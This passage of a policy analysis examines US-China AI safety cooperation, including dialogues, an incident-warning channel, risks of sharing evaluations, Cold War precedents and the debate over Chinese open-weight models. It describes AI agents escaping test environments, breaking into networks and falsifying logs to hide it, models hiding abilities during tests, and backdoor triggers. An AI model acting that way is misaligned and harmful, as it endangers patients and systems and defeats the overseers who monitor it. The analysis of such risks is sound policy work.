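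Chinese institutions have begun to prepare alternatives. After the dispute, CAST and other national bodies asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how these could become more competitive, according to a scientist involved in one of them. Stronger Chinese conferences need not harm safety research. A strong conference in Shanghai that accepted papers from anyone would give researchers another place to meet, possibly one that some could reach more easily. But safety research would suffer if each country gave career credit only for its own conferences, because researchers would have a reason to write for domestic reviewers, and a flaw that a foreign reviewer might have spotted could go unnoticed for longer.

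NeurIPS holds satellite meetings partly to spread a very large event over several places, but they could also preserve some contact in a split. Researchers who could not travel to Atlanta might still go to Paris or Sydney. They would meet fewer American colleagues there, and many of the useful conversations at a conference are unplanned.

### Rules on partners, money and travel

American academics can usually work openly with Chinese colleagues, but they have to make several checks first. Under the guidance that Bucknall and colleagues describe, academics working with people in a rival country typically need to consider whether others could misuse the results and whether a partner has military links. They may also have to check names against sanctions lists and check whether any software or technology they share needs an export licence. The export rules exempt fundamental research, which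 broadly means work that the researchers intend to publish. Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, people on federally funded projects must also certify that they do not belong to a foreign talent programme that the government classes as malign.

The Wire China reports that Washington has restricted joint research with Chinese entities, especially in advanced AI. The government has also curbed private American investment in Chinese AI start-ups.

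Caution seems to discourage contact between American and Chinese researchers as much as the rules themselves do. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University who helped organise NeurIPS in 2025, told The Wire China that he saw very few, if any, collaborations between the two countries, and that people worried even about giving a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at an American public university said that "everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side", and that he was careful with Chinese colleagues even though all his research was public. His department now struggles to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. These are individual impressions, and Ren's is gloomier than the co-authorship data. But neither man has an obvious reason to exaggerate, and both describe researchers avoiding contact out of fear, which is one sign of a split.

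This caution makes the effects of a new rule hard to predict. A university lawyer who is unsure whether a project is legal risks little by refusing it, but approving it could expose the researcher to an investigation. The NeurIPS handbook followed the same logic and set a stricter rule than the law did. If Congress banned joint work on a narrow set of dangerous subjects, universities might well stop a wider set of projects.

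China also limits travel, though less openly. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. China later barred two Manus executives from leaving the country during the review of the company's sale to Meta, according to a Reuters story in The Standard. That case is weak evidence of whether an ordinary university researcher can attend a workshop. The advice to avoid the United States could matter more, because it reaches the senior people whom organisers of international dialogues most want to invite. There is also no published rule to challenge.

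### The dialogues that remain

Several channels bring American and Chinese scientists together on AI safety. One is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of small meetings of senior researchers. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell from Western universities, and Andrew Yao from Tsinghua. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping people build weapons of mass destruction. A meeting in Venice later that year called for research on verification, meaning ways to check whether a developer or country is keeping its promises. The group met again in Shanghai in July 2025.

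The International AI Safety Report is larger and more official. Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute. About 30 countries, including China and the United States, nominated members of the advisory panel for the first full edition, which came out in January 2025. A second followed in February 2026. The report summarises the scientific evidence on what advanced AI can do and how well safeguards work, but it does not recommend policies. That probably makes it easier for rival governments to take part, and the report gives them a common account of the evidence to argue from.

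More than 100 people contributed to the Singapore Consensus of May 2025, which grew out of a conference in Singapore the month before. Researchers from the leading American AI companies attended, along with academics from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They agreed on research priorities in three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and keeping control of systems once they are in use. Laboratories in both countries can use the list to see what colleagues elsewhere consider urgent, though nobody has to follow it.

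China also has its own safety bodies. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which began work in early 2025, is a network of existing institutions that speaks for China in discussions with foreign AI safety institutes. Concordia AI, an organisation in Beijing, tracks Chinese safety research and publishes on it in English. In July 2025, Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, released a framework for managing the risks of advanced models. The laboratory then tested Chinese and American models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks, deception and self-replication, and concluded that none had crossed its most serious thresholds. Models have improved so quickly that those results are now old, but anyone could read the methods and repeat the tests.

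Most of this is what Bucknall and colleagues call coordination, in which people state shared views or pursue the same goals separately. Collaboration means doing the work together, as the American and British safety institutes did when they tested models jointly. The dialogues have produced statements, priorities and surveys of evidence, but few shared experiments. (Bucknall and colleagues are not neutral observers here, since the paper's authors include Bengio and staff of the Safe AI Forum, which organises the International Dialogues.)

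The dialogues could probably survive the early stages of a split, because they need only a few dozen people and evidence that is already public. But they depend on a small group. Bengio, for example, chairs the safety report, has joined the International Dialogues and helped write the Singapore Consensus. If Beijing kept a handful of its senior scientists at home, or American universities told theirs to stay away, several channels would weaken at once. Video calls could replace some of the meetings, but they would be a poor substitute for private conversations about topics a scientist is not sure he may discuss.

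### Whether little would be lost

Co-authorship figures suggest that separation would probably lead to few lost safety papers in the first year or two. Most American safety papers have no foreign author, so most would still appear. Researchers could also still read Chinese papers without filling in any forms, as long as China allowed publication.

Co-authorship counts are weaker evidence of what joint papers are worth. In 2015, a team led by He Kaiming at Microsoft Research Asia, which the American company set up in Beijing in 1998, introduced residual networks, one of the most widely used ideas in modern AI. Each layer in these networks adds its result to what it received instead of replacing it, which made very deep networks much easier to train. Today's language models still use this method, and safety researchers who study a model's activations often read them from that running total.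 One such paper would barely change a co-authorship count. But it is a single memorable success, and many joint projects produce nothing important, so it shows that the loss from a split could be large, not that it would be.

The share of joint work is also small partly because of the barriers. If researchers avoid Chinese partners because they fear an investigation, the low number of joint papers is not evidence that they had little to gain from working together. Zhang's finding that partnership peaked in 2019 suggests that demand was once higher, though changes in funding and in the strength of Chinese universities may explain some of the decline.

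Joint work also helps researchers get to know each other. Suppose a laboratory in Shanghai reports that a model has learned to hide its abilities during tests. An American who has worked with the team can ask what went wrong in earlier attempts and how sure the team is of the result. Without that contact, the American would have to rely on the paper or repeat the experiment, which could take weeks. Existing contacts would survive the start of a ban, since researchers would still know how to reach each other. They would fade as those researchers retired or changed jobs, and fewer doctoral students would arrive to replace them.

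## Which warnings, test results and methods rivals can share

American and Chinese researchers who stay in touch still have to decide what they can safely tell each other. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could also help a rival's army. A test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon may contain details of the weapon. A warning that an AI system has escaped its developer's control reveals much less, and in September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for such warnings.

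### Four ways that sharing can go wrong

Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks that a government takes when it works with a rival on AI safety:

1. The work may make AI systems more capable everywhere. This side effect is called a capability spillover. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and makes it more useful as well as safer.
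2. The rival may gain more than the government does.
3. The work may expose secrets about something other than AI. Researchers who want to know whether an AI system could attack a country's networks need to know where those networks are weak.
4. The rival may use the project to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides use.

The second risk matters more to Washington because the best American models are ahead, so the United States has more to lose by giving away a technique. The third matters to both governments because both would rather hide the weaknesses in their power grids and hospitals. A capability spillover can be a reason to hesitate over a project even when no foreign partner is involved.

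### Why checks and common procedures carry less risk

Bucknall and colleagues assessed these risks in four areas of research: verification mechanisms, which check whether a claim about an AI system is true; protocols, which are agreed procedures and standards; infrastructure, which means shared software and computers; and evaluations, which measure what a model can do and how safe it is. The table summarizes their reasoning.

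| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Larger gain for the rival | Exposure of secrets | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely for most methods | Unlikely if the check covers only known claims | Inspectors may see more than they need | A hidden flaw could let a rival fake compliance |
| Protocols | Unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable | No access to AI systems, but a rival may skew the rules |
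| Infrastructure | Possible, because the same tools speed up other AI research | Limited, because partners can see how others use a shared system | Possible if it builds on national systems | Misuse of computers, or tampering |
| Evaluations | Mostly indirect | Possible through techniques that draw out a model's best performance | High for cyber and weapons tests | Low for shared question sets, higher for joint tests |

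Verification methods are well suited to sharing between rivals because they check a claim instead of uncovering something new. If a developer says it trained a model on a particular dataset, a verification method only has to show whether that is true, while an evaluation might try to work out from the model what the data was. A rival who helps design the verification method learns how to check the claim, which is little help in training a better model.

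The Open Skies Treaty lets member countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. The aircraft may carry only certified sensors with a fixed resolution, so the country being observed knows in advance how much the other can see. A check on AI training could be limited in the same way. It might confirm that a developer used less than an agreed amount of computing without showing what the developer computed.

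Verification still has weak points. Inspectors who visit a data centre to count chips could also study its security. A rival could help design a check with a hidden flaw and use it later to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. More fundamentally, the methods for checking how developers use computing were still at an early stage in 2025, so work that is safe to share may take years to become useful.

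Protocols carry little risk because they mostly record what both sides already know. Two governments could agree that developers must report an escaped agent within a day, without either having to explain how its companies build agents. The risk they do carry is more political, since a country can push for standards that favour its own companies. Bucknall and colleagues say Chinese organisations have done this at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, though they consider such abuse the exception.

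Evaluations are harder to share because a good tester looks for ways to make a model perform as well as it can. Researchers found, for example, that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks. If an institute found a similar trick for cyberattacks, sharing it would also show a rival how to attack better. Test questions are sensitive too, because a rival who had the questions from CAISI's private PortBench test could train models to pass it.

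Results are easier to share than the techniques or questions behind them. A government can report that a model completed a simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and describe the test conditions, without revealing the prompts it used. CAISI and UK AISI published this kind of result for Kimi K3. Rivals could also work together fairly safely on making tests more reliable, for example by finding ways to detect whether a model saw the answers during training.

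Bucknall and colleagues ranked the areas by reasoning about each one and did not try to measure the benefits. Their ranking shows where cooperation is least likely to backfire, which may not be where it would prevent the most harm. Evaluations of cyber and biological abilities are among the riskiest things to share, but they are also how a government would find out that a model had become dangerous.

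### Where American and Chinese concerns overlap

Cooperation also needs a subject that both governments care about. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looks for such subjects in 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including government policies, company white papers and the papers that developers publish with new models. It leaves out international declarations to focus on what each country tells its own people.

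Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read the documents line by line in the original languages. They extracted 430 passages and labelled each by its subject, either a risk or a governance method. Two of the researchers then independently graded the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
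| Strong | Too little transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and officials together |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; models that people cannot explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

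The two countries agree most on fairly uncontroversial subjects, such as the need for AI to be reliable. Dangerous capabilities matter more to national security. Both countries mention chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, but they often mean different things. When the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked think tank, tested models, it treated hazardous chemicals as a type of illegal content, grouping them with gambling and pornography. In American documents, the question was how much a model adds to what a would-be attacker could already find on the internet.

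This difference would make shared test results hard to interpret. A model that refuses to describe a nerve agent might pass a test for illegal content but fail an American-style test if it helped someone fix a failed synthesis without naming the product. If officials shared only "passed" or "failed", each side could misunderstand what the other had found, so they would first need to agree on what each test measures.

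The study also found weak overlap on disclosing information, which an incident channel depends on. But the documents date from April 2024 or earlier, and much of the American evidence comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues did not calculate how often their graders agreed. Saad Siddiqui was also a lead author of the study by Bucknall and colleagues, so the two studies are not independent evidence about what rivals should discuss.

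Chinese concern about loss of control has probably become more visible since 2024, when the team found only some evidence of it and far more evidence of the same concern in American documents. By October 2026, China's Commerce Ministry was citing loss of control as a reason to restrict exports of AI technology.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

The US and Chinese governments had already held a meeting dedicated to AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans would keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

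The current talks began in September 2026. China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides held their "first dialogue" on AI during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the dialogue, the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported. Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington, and both governments announced an agreement on AI afterwards.

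The US and Chinese accounts of the agreement are nearly the same. The White House said in a fact sheet that the countries had set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, would hold another exchange by November, and had agreed on a communication channel for SI incidents (reported in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. Xinhua listed the same commitments but called the technology artificial intelligence (*China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026).

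The governments disagree more about where the talks should lead. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI and said the United Nations should have a central role in governing it, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The two governments can warn each other about an escaped agent without the UN, so this disagreement need not stop the channel from working, but it would matter more if the talks moved on to common rules.

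Neither government has publicly explained how the channel would work. The White House fact sheet did not define "incident", and Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, but each government would still have to decide what counts as a threat.

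In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of the technology, according to prepared remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Yeni Şafak reports that he had earlier named two possible subjects: AI agents that nobody can control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

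Rivals can safely share some "best practices for testing", such as protocols for how many attempts to give a model or when to test it. Sharing the prompts that bring out a model's best performance in a cyberattack is risky, because a rival could use them.

In the same speech Bessent said the US aim was "to de-risk, not to decouple", according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Less than a week later the Commerce Department announced its limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. China threatened countermeasures, but Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks together and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). According to the Chinese account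 of the meeting, there would be more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

The next day Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to establish "joint guardrails" on AI, though he had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this. An unwritten promise is better than none, but officers in either country would struggle to work out which decisions it covers.

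聯合新聞網 reported that the two governments confirmed 27 November for the next AI round and that officials prepared for it within the trade negotiations. That arrangement gives the AI talks senior leaders and regular meetings, but a collapse of the trade talks could end the AI talks too, at a time when the two governments would be most likely to misread an accident. The AI channel would be more dependable if its staff kept working whatever happened to tariffs.

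According to VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most that current relations allow. But he thinks talking could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

### An AI agent in a hospital network

Suppose an AI agent escapes an American company's test environment and breaks into the network of a hospital in Chengdu. Nobody told it to harm patients, but its activity locks doctors out of their records. Parts of this have already happened. Agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July, and Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA.

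The hospital would probably notice the damage first, but its staff would see only strange log-ins and failing computers, and could not easily tell an AI agent from a human criminal. The American developer could more easily work out what happened by comparing its own records with the time of the break-in, but only if it is watching and its records are accurate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

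Someone then has to tell the US government. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without that requirement, a company that feared lawsuits or a falling share price might spend the weekend investigating privately. Triolo also thinks each government would need technical staff for the channel, perhaps at an existing AI safety institute. Here, American staff would contact their Chinese counterparts, who would contact the hospital. If the hospital discovered the agent first, the message would have to go the other way.

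The two governments also need a threshold to keep trivial alerts out of the channel. VOA's experts suggested different ones. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo thinks the likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. Chan's threshold would produce fewer alerts, but the Chengdu hospital might not be warned until its doctors had already lost their records. Triolo's would produce an earlier warning, along with many alerts about minor incidents, such as an agent getting into an unprotected web server.

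A combination would probably work better. The rule could require a government to send a warning when an agent has entered a system on an agreed list, such as hospitals, power grids and banks, and the developer cannot confirm that it has stopped the agent. The developer may see only a network address, not that it belongs to a hospital, so the rule should also cover foreign systems that the developer cannot quickly identify. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, suggests quickly alerting both leaders to the most serious cases, such as an incident affecting nuclear command systems. Technical staff could handle most others.

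The first message could be short and still be useful.

| Information | Use to the hospital | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent escaped, and whether it is still running | Shows how far back to search | Very little |
| The network addresses and accounts it is using | Lets staff block it | Very little, since the hospital's own logs may show them |
| A technical contact who is on duty | Lets staff ask questions | Very little |
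| The software flaw it used to get in | Lets staff close the gap | A way into every other system with the same flaw |
| The full record of its actions | Helps staff find all the damage | The model's abilities and the developer's test methods |
| The model's weights or training methods | None in an emergency | The developer's most valuable secrets |

The software flaw is the hardest item to decide on. If American hospitals use the same software, describing the flaw to Beijing could put them at risk, but withholding it could leave the Chengdu hospital open to a second break-in. The sender could ask the software's maker to prepare a fix and tell the hospital which service to switch off without explaining how the attack works, although naming the service still gives a skilled reader a hint about where to look.

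China would also have secrets to protect. To help the American developer stop the agent, Chinese officials might have to say which machines it reached and how the hospital's network connects to others. They would want some assurance that American intelligence agencies would not use that information. Triolo told VOA that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

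Delay gives an attack more time to spread. Suppose the warning passes from the developer to Washington, then to Beijing, then to the hospital, taking two hours at each step. If the agent reaches a new machine every ten minutes, it will reach 36 more before the warning arrives. Doctors might have to postpone operations or treat patients without knowing their allergies. These numbers are invented, but the attack on Hugging Face spread through several internal systems in a weekend.

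A late warning is also less believable. If Chinese investigators traced the traffic to an American data centre before Washington said anything, they could reasonably suspect a deliberate attack. Washington could also describe a real attack as an accident in a quick warning, but the warning would still let the hospital block the agent while officials argued about the cause.

The channel would work less well for open-weight models. Suppose instead that the agent runs on Kimi K3 and enters the network of a hospital in Ohio. If somebody had downloaded the weights and was running them on a rented server in a third country, the Chinese developer, Moonshot, would have no logs and Beijing would have nothing to report. The server's owner might be the only person able to stop the agent. American officials could still ask through the channel whether China knew anything, and Moonshot's engineers might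 help them understand the model's behaviour. But the two governments should not treat the country where a model was developed as evidence of who launched the agent.

The two governments could agree on what counts as an "incident" before they face a case like this. Bucknall and colleagues list incident standards among the protocols that rivals could develop together, covering which events to report, to whom and in how much detail. The governments could then send each other practice warnings about a fictional hospital and time the messages. This would reveal no real secrets, and any delays would show them where to add staff.

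### Two precedents from the Cold War

Despite their Cold War rivalry, the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. These devices prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues attribute the sharing to the clear benefit to both countries of avoiding accidental escalation, and to the simplicity of the early devices, which Americans could explain without revealing sensitive facts about their weapons.

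Rivals can share some AI safety methods without revealing how to build a better model. For example, an American laboratory could explain how it cuts a test environment off from the internet, and a Chinese laboratory could copy the arrangement. If that prevented a model from escaping in Shanghai, Americans would benefit too.

But many AI safety methods are harder to separate from the technology they protect. Training a model to follow instructions makes it more useful for almost anything, including military work, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. Governments also keep their nuclear weapons under guard, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove its safeguards. And sharing a design does not ensure that the other side will use it.

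The second precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists visited each other's nuclear test sites and measured the size of an explosion at each. The two governments had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground tests, but they disagreed about how to check compliance. The joint measurements helped them make progress on arms control.

In an AI version, American and Chinese institutes could start by running the same tests on the same copy of a public model, such as Qwen or gpt-oss, then compare their scores and look for the causes of any difference. Neither side would have to reveal a secret model, and both would learn whether they could trust each other's measurements before anything important depended on them. A split that cut off access to each other's open-weight models would make even this simple exercise harder.

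AI models are also harder to measure than nuclear explosions. Instruments can estimate an explosion's energy from its shock, but no single number describes how dangerous a model is, and a model's score can change with better prompts or a little more training. The nuclear scientists also had an agreed limit to check. The United States and China have set no limit on AI models, so their scientists could compare methods but would have no treaty to enforce with them.

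### What each side shares with its partners

Allied governments already share much more than an incident channel would provide. The American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024, which required the company's cooperation. They also tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026. Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have run a joint trial of testing methods using Britain's Inspect software and Singapore's Project Moonshot, which is unrelated to Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi. The network did not include China when it began in 2024. The G7 countries have worked on common guidance for AI developers through the Hiroshima Process.

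China has taken part in some of the wider agreements. It signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which recognised that AI could cause catastrophic harm, and it backed an American resolution on AI at the United Nations in 2024. It did not join the governments' statement at the Seoul summit that year, but Siddiqui and colleagues note that the Chinese company Z.ai signed the companies' commitments there. Signatories promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would handle serious risks from their models. Seventeen companies in China have also signed separate voluntary safety commitments organised by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology.

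Chinese researchers can use some of what the American and British teams produce, such as the published results on Kimi K3 and UK AISI's free Inspect software. They miss what happens before publication, including early access to new American models and private discussions of tests that failed or gave confusing results. Those discussions contain much of a testing team's practical knowledge. The American and British teams can also tell each other about a worrying result before they are ready to publish it, while a Chinese team would have to wait.

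Access to models is also unequal. CAISI can test downloaded Chinese models without permission, while a Chinese institute that wants to test the strongest American models with their safeguards off depends on companies that have little reason to help.

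## Whether separation would make either country safer

Supporters of separation think Chinese open-weight models are dangerous enough to justify losing the research, contacts and warnings that a split would cost. They rely on some or all of six claims:

1. Chinese models may have flaws or biases that ordinary tests miss.
2. Dependence on them gives Beijing leverage, as dependence on Huawei's equipment did.
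3. Chinese developers built them with capabilities taken from American models.
4. Powerful open weights arm criminals, and restrictions would reduce the danger.
5. A longer American lead would buy time for safety work.
6. Start-ups, scientists and allies could bear the cost.

Each of these arguments has some merit. But even if one justifies keeping a model out of a power station, it may be a poor reason to ban people from downloading the model, and an even poorer reason for a US-China split.

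### What the House committees asked for

The most detailed official case against Chinese open-weight models is a joint report that two committees of the US House of Representatives published on 20 November 2026. The Republican chairmen responsible were John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino (press release, House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026). Over seven months they collected documents from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also received classified briefings and consulted AI developers (foreword to the report, published by the House Committee on Homeland Security).

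The report makes 12 recommendations. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the government would keep Chinese models out of its own systems and out of work on federal contracts. It would also remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and bar recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending the money on them. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes other proposals, including systematic tests of Chinese models and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product.

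The committees do not appear to have asked for a general ban on private use. In a July letter to DoorDash, which the House Committee on Homeland Security quoted, the chairmen accepted that companies have practical reasons to choose Chinese models. They favoured "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications".

The recommendations could still reach further than they appear to. Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi, so a programmer who used it on a federal contract might break the rule without knowing. The prohibition would also cover much of the economy if officials defined critical infrastructure as loosely as Moolenaar did when the inquiry began. He said Airbnb's and Anysphere's choice of models threatened "critical infrastructure Americans use every day", according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation,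 security risks*.

### What the companies in the dispute sell

Most of the companies arguing about Chinese models would gain or lose money from a ban. Y Combinator's group of start-ups published a letter defending open-weight models on 22 July, and Nvidia's group of larger companies published its own two days later. More than 230 companies and organisations have since signed the second letter, according to dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*. That letter never mentions China, as Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) points out.

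| Company | Position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Defends open weights | Sells chips to people who run models |
| Microsoft | Defends open weights | Rents out computing power for running models, but also owns part of OpenAI |
| Dell | Defends open weights | Sells servers to companies that run their own models |
| Meta | Defends open weights | Publishes open-weight models |
| Y Combinator and start-ups | Defend open weights | Would pay more for AI without cheap models |
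| OpenAI | An executive warned of "full AI communism" | Sells closed models that cheap open ones undercut, though it also publishes gpt-oss |
| Anthropic | Denies wanting a ban; supports mandatory tests | Sells closed models that cheap open ones undercut |
| SpaceX, which owns Cursor | May phase out Chinese models | Develops its own Grok models |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Such a rule would apply regardless of nationality, but it might still favour companies like his, because developers can repair a closed model after release but not an open one.

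These interests make some of the evidence hard to check, though they don't make anyone's argument wrong. American AI companies hold the account records behind their claims of distillation, and Y Combinator's letter cites a survey of founders in its own network.

### Flaws that ordinary tests miss

A developer could train a coding model to write secure software except when the prompt contains a particular phrase, known as a trigger. For a five-word trigger drawn from a 50,000-word vocabulary, a tester would have about 3 × 10²³ combinations to try. A clean test result therefore cannot rule out such a backdoor, especially when testers don't have the training data.

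The committees make this argument in general terms, warning that Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Moolenaar went further in April, telling Jones (2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*) that the models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities". But nobody seems to have published an example of a deliberate backdoor in a major Chinese open-weight model. Uren (2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*) calls the report "a bit handwavy" on this point, because any AI system might have security problems that are hard to detect.

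The evidence for visible flaws is much better. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites a finding that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than their American counterparts to follow malicious instructions. In 2025 the House Select Committee on China claimed that DeepSeek manipulated more than 85% of its answers on subjects such as democracy and Taiwan. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, warns that these information controls spread as other countries adopt the models. Such manipulation would matter a lot in a history tutor but very little in software that reschedules deliveries. Ordinary tests can reveal flaws like these.

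Some of the concern about data applies to Chinese online services, not to model weights. The House Select Committee on China found in 2025 that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China through its own infrastructure. A company that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own machines does not send its data to DeepSeek, unless it gives the model internet access and the model misuses it.

Supporters of separation can reply that Chinese authorities could order a developer to plant a backdoor, and that an American company has less reason to attack American customers. But the developer would take a big risk, because every downloaded copy would preserve the evidence. The industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues that open weights let a broad community of researchers examine models and find vulnerabilities. That is true, but the tools are still poor. The probe that Casademunt and colleagues trained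 on Qwen raised too many false alarms to be relied on alone, even though they already knew what kind of falsehood to look for.

In the meantime, users can limit the harm that a hidden flaw could do. DoorDash told the committees that it treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and surrounds the model with overlapping guardrails. It also checks a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, which shows that nobody has altered the file since the developer published it but can't show that the original was safe.

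These precautions are probably enough for a food delivery company but not for a weapon or a power grid, where one bad action could kill people. The risk of hidden flaws is a good reason to keep models that nobody can verify out of those systems, including American models whose training data outsiders cannot inspect.

### Dependence and the Huawei comparison

In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American telecoms networks. Small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The House report's foreword predicts that Chinese models will be harder to trace than equipment, because a company can download a model, adapt and rename it, and pass it on inside other products.

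The committees also argue that Beijing wants this dependence. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy wrote approvingly of "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The committees say leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses with state support, and that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes how the dependence could grow, with widespread use of Chinese models leading to improvements that attract more users. Alibaba's Qwen already had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face in March.

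The comparison with Huawei is weakest on Beijing's leverage. A telecoms network needs spare parts and updates from its supplier, whereas Beijing could withhold only the next version of a model. Companies can also replace a model much faster than a telecoms network, and the committees themselves estimate that replacing a model can take months. Cursor told them it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. A small start-up would find this harder than Cursor, whose owner develops its own models.

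Dependence on closed American models gives Washington more immediate leverage. In June, the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

Withholding the next Chinese version could still do a lot of damage if American competitors had given up by then. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank, told Smalley that China uses state policy and capital to kill competition. If nobody in the United States were training good open-weight models by 2030, a Chinese cut-off would force American companies to choose between ageing models and expensive closed ones.

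But this is a better argument for building an American alternative than for a ban, because a ban would deprive American users of new Chinese models just as a cut-off by Beijing would. The committees do propose a national initiative to give American open-weight developers public computing power, shared testing facilities and government customers. Phasing out Chinese models gradually would be less disruptive once those developers offered comparable models. Until then, companies can protect themselves by keeping copies of the weights and testing a second model they could switch to.

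### What Chinese models owe to American ones

According to the America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have all reported attempts to distil their models (train other models on their answers) without permission. OpenAI reportedly found evidence of distillation by DeepSeek in early 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1. In September 2026, Anthropic made a similar claim about several developers, including Z.ai and Moonshot.

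US officials have made similar accusations. In July the director of the White House science office said Moonshot may have run a covert platform for large-scale distillation, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security. According to the committees' November report, federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers. Moonshot credits Kimi K3's gains to the model's design rather than distillation. Both sides could be partly right, because a company can copy some abilities and develop others itself.

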